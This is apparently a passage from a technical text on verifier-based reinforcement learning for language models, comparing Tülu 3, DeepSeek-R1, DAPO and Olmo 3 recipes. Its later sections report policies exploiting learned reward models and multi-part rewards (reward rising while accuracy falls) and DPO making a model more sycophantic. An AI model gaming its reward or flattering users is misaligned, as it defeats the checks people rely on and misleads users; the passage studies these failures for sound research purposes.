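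$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[v(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha&\text{if the answer is correct}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The VinePPO experiments had already trained models on checked maths answers. Tülu 3 made such training one stage in building a general assistant.

A verifier can be simple. For school maths, it extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the known answer. For code, it runs unit tests. For an instruction such as "write exactly three paragraphs", it counts the paragraphs.

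### One maths problem through a training step

For the earlier problem, 17 × 24, the policy writes four answers, and the verifier compares the last number in each with 408. One answer is correct, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO's formula gives these advantages.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
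| 17 × 24 = 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 340 + 68 = 398 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update makes every token in the first answer more likely and every token in the other three less likely. The last answer goes wrong only in the final sum, but the update also penalises its correct first step, "340 + 68". The first answer contains the same tokens and raises their probability three times as much as the last answer lowers it, so on balance they should become more likely.

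Suppose the software takes several gradient steps on these answers, and the first few raise the probability of "68" in the correct answer from 0.40 to 0.50. The ratio is now 1.25, which is above the usual upper limit of 1.2, so this token's gradient is zero until the next batch. The software then discards the answers and samples new ones. If three of the next four are correct, each correct answer gets only +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are correct, this problem no longer changes the policy.

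### Tülu 3: a verifier after DPO

Lambert and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They ran SFT on about 940,000 prompts, then a length-normalised version of DPO on pairs that included the model's own responses. Finally, they ran RLVR on about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and half instructions with constraints that a program could check. A correct response earned 10 points, and a response that never ended lost 10.

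They optimised this reward with PPO and kept the critic, the reference model and the KL penalty. They still trained a reward model, because the critic worked better when it started as a copy of that model than as a copy of the DPO model. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's reward made the results noisier, so they left them out.

| Model | Stage | Average | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Safety |
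|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | SFT | 60.6 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 93.1 |
| 8B | DPO | 64.7 | 84.3 | 42.0 | 81.1 | 87.2 |
| 8B | RLVR | 65.1 | 87.6 | 43.7 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| 70B | SFT | 72.6 | 91.1 | 53.7 | 82.1 | 94.4 |
| 70B | DPO | 76.2 | 93.5 | 62.3 | 82.6 | 89.0 |
| 70B | RLVR | 76.2 | 93.5 | 63.0 | 83.2 | 88.3 |
| 405B | SFT | 77.5 | 93.6 | 63.4 | 82.4 | 87.7 |
| 405B | DPO | 79.6 | 94.2 | 59.9 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
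| 405B | RLVR | 80.7 | 95.5 | 67.3 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

At 8 billion parameters, DPO added 4.1 points to the average score, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) added only 0.4. RLVR's clearest success was at 405 billion parameters, where it raised the MATH score by 7.4 points after DPO had lowered it.

RLVR mostly improved scores on the three tests it had trained for, either with their own training questions or with the same types of constraint. The researchers also chose the final 8B model from several checkpoints by its MATH and IFEval scores, which somewhat inflates the gains on those two tests. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other tests. With weaker KL penalties, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score usually fell. A correct verifier therefore did not prevent over-optimisation, at least as measured on skills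 it did not test.

### DeepSeek-R1: rules first, preferences last

DeepSeek-AI gave verifiers a much larger role. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Its reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning between specified markers.

At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. Training took 101,000 GPU hours, which *DeepSeek-R1* values at $202,000.

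DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model on reasoning tasks because it had found that policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model to keep up would take a lot of compute and complicate the pipeline. It skipped SFT because human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so imitating them might limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero had already learned some reasoning in pretraining, possibly in part from web pages that contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

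For the main R1 model, DeepSeek-AI alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning. The table compares R1-Zero with each stage of R1. Codeforces is a programming competition site, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's responses to a baseline model's.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL with rules only | 77.9 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
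| R1, stage 1 | SFT on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | RL with rules only | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | RL with rules and preference rewards | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

The last stage brought back learned rewards for general requests. DeepSeek-AI trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. It trained a safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

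It used these rewards only for the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the policy could learn to exploit them. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. In the final stage, the AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points and the AIME score by only 1.7, so the preference rewards probably improved R1 a good deal as a chatbot. But the stage also included more rule-based training, and we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from each.

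### Which parts survived

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the most parts. The next table compares its recipe with InstructGPT's and two of the stages above.

| Part | InstructGPT | Tülu 3 8B, RLVR | R1, stage 2 | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward model | Verifier | Rules | Verifier and length penalty |
| Gradient steps per batch of samples | 8 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
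| Clipping limit, $\epsilon$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 below, 0.28 above |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | None |
| Reference model | SFT model | DPO model | Recent policy | None |
| Critic | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All four sample from the current policy or a recent copy of it. R1 and DAPO both generate 8,192 responses at a time and then take 16 gradient steps, so the last step uses responses from a policy 15 updates old. Lambert and colleagues generated responses on separate processors during training and always trained on the second-latest batch. Meta's comparison of offline and online DPO suggests that small delays like these do little harm on maths.

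Outcome-based reinforcement learning also kept clipping, but *DAPO* changed the upper limit. When ByteDance's researchers tried ordinary PPO and GRPO, the policy's entropy fell quickly and many answers to the same question became nearly identical. A fixed ratio limit allows only a small absolute increase in a rare token's probability, so *DAPO* raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. A token that reaches the limit on ten batches in a row then becomes about 12 times as likely, instead of about 6. The lower limit stays at 0.8, because relaxing it would let training push more tokens' probabilities towards zero.

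R1's $\epsilon$ of 10 is far looser, letting a token's ratio rise to 11 before its gradient vanishes. The lower limit of −9 has no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek-AI reports that smaller values of $\epsilon$ removed the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while larger values could make training unstable.

Large ratios can still cause trouble because PPO's objective does not clip them for bad tokens. If a bad token's ratio reaches 50, its gradient is 50 times as strong as at the start of the batch. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model trained with a modified DAPO, notes that abnormally large ratios can appear in large-scale training. Dual-clip PPO, a common remedy, clips large ratios for bad tokens too, but it adds a setting to tune.

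The KL penalty changed the most. *DAPO* drops it because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The original reason for the penalty is also weaker with a verifier, which, unlike a reward model, stays just as accurate however far the policy moves.

The usual form of the penalty can also discourage long answers, because it adds up over tokens. If the policy differs from the reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token and $\beta$ is 0.05, a 200-token answer loses 0.1 points and a 10,000-token answer loses 5. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the long answer would score −4 even when correct, while a wrong short answer would score −0.1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason to prefer GRPO, which puts the penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

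DeepSeek-AI kept a weak penalty but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but no longer keeps it close to the original model. That makes it closer in purpose to TRPO's trust region than to the penalty in RLHF.

Removing the penalty is risky because the penalty also protected qualities that no verifier measures. Lian warns that without it, the policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. R1-Zero mixed languages even with its weak penalty. For R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which stopped the mixing but slightly lowered coding performance.

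DAPO's changes raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 30 with plain GRPO to 50. The new clipping limit added only 2 points when introduced, equivalent to less than one problem out of 30. Discarding groups in which every answer scored the same added 8 points, the largest gain. DAPO reports no separate result for removing the KL penalty, so the evidence for that choice is mostly that the complete recipe worked.

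In some pipelines, the reward model's only remaining use was to initialise the critic, so dropping the critic made the reward model unnecessary. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model needed no reward model for RLVR once its developers switched to GRPO, which has no critic. Training without a critic, reward model or reference model needs no more memory than SFT, apart from the memory used to generate responses.

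### DPO can learn from a verifier too

A verifier can also produce preference pairs. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that uses only the known final answers and needs no judgement of the reasoning:

```
repeat for several rounds:
    sample N solutions to each problem from the current model
    compare each final answer with the known one
    pair correct solutions with incorrect ones
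    train on the DPO loss plus an SFT loss on the correct solutions
    use the result as the next round's starting point and reference model
```

If three of eight solutions are correct, they can form up to 15 pairs. The SFT term guards against likelihood displacement.

The reference model changes each round, as it does in R1, so the policy can end up far from where it started. The method samples only between rounds, so it falls between offline and online DPO. Meta's experiments later showed that DPO with checked answers and regularly refreshed samples could match GRPO on maths. So switching to verifiers doesn't require a policy gradient.

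### Where preference training sits in current recipes

Developers of closed models publish little about their training, so the best evidence comes from open ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) follows the same order as Tülu 3, with SFT first, then DPO, then RLVR. After DPO, 1,000 steps of RLVR raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over ten tests from 72.7 to 74.1, with gains on seven tests and losses on three. RLVR consistently gave better results when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model.

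Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs involve no human judgement. In a large part of the data, Qwen3-32B generated the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, on the assumption that the larger model's response was better. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered the SFT model's score on every test, while DPO on the pairs improved it. The model evidently learned something from the contrast between strong and weak responses that it didn't learn by imitating the strong ones.

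The contrast also made Olmo 3 7B more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after RLVR. Pairs made from a large and a small model raised the rate more than pairs judged by GPT did. RLVR rewards correct answers and obeyed constraints, so it does not specifically discourage sycophancy.

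The three-stage recipe is still in use. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) calls it typical of modern post-training. The paper's version starts from Olmo 3's 7B base model and uses 2.15 million examples for SFT, 260,000 pairs for DPO and 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The developers of Apertus 1.5 also tested several forms of DPO in 2026.

However, in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) describes a shift in computing power towards RLVR and says that preference methods now develop more slowly, outside the industry's main focus. The reinforcement learning run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, or about 150,000 GPU hours. The model was still improving when the developers had to stop.

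### Tasks that a program cannot check

RLVR needs problems with checkable answers, and developers sometimes change the problems to get them. For DAPO's training set of 17,000 maths problems, a language model rewrote questions so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt b)/c$, the answer to the new question was $a+b+c$. This kept the checker from rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form.

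DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. Proofs written in a formal language don't have this problem, since a program can check every step. R1's science questions were all multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a random guess had a 12.5% to 25% chance of earning the same full reward as an answer reached by sound reasoning.

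Slow checks are another limit. In early 2025, R1 had little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long, but Lambert now describes training agents over many turns as the main development of 2026.

For tasks with no reliable check, such as writing, developers still use the older methods. DeepSeek-AI used human-annotated examples for SFT and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning with learned rewards. The Tülu and Olmo developers teach general preferences with DPO before RLVR. Developers can also give a judge model the correct answer and have it check whether a response agrees, as DeepSeek-AI did to select some of R1's SFT data. The judge can handle free-text answers, but it is a learned model, so a policy trained against it could learn to exploit its mistakes.

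### One bit for a long answer

A pass-or-fail check gives at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. It gives a full bit only when the policy has an even chance of being right. At a 10% success rate, it gives 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% it gives 0.08. Checking R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers therefore gave at most 0.7 megabytes of information about correctness, although each answer could be tens of thousands of tokens long.

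A human comparison also gives at most one bit, but the model may have to write far more to get one bit from a verifier. A labeller can compare two short summaries, while a reasoning model may write 30,000 tokens for a single pass or fail. SFT, by contrast, supplies a target for every token. RLVR makes up for its sparse feedback with volume, because a program can check millions of answers without tiring out labellers or paying them by the hour.

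### Gaming the verifier

A confident tone does not affect a verifier's score, but the score still measures only part of what people want. A program that only checks whether a response has three paragraphs will give full marks even if they are nonsense. Lambert and colleagues found over-optimisation on their constraint prompts too, even though the program checked the constraints as intended.

The risk grows when developers add more rewards to compensate for sparse feedback. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma also trained a search agent with a five-component reward, which the policy learned to exploit.

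For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and four desirable habits, such as using the search tool, earn 0.3 each. A wrong answer that shows all four habits scores 1.2, more than a correct answer that shows none. To prevent this, Verma made the other rewards depend on correctness. If they count only when the answer is right, the wrong answer scores 0.
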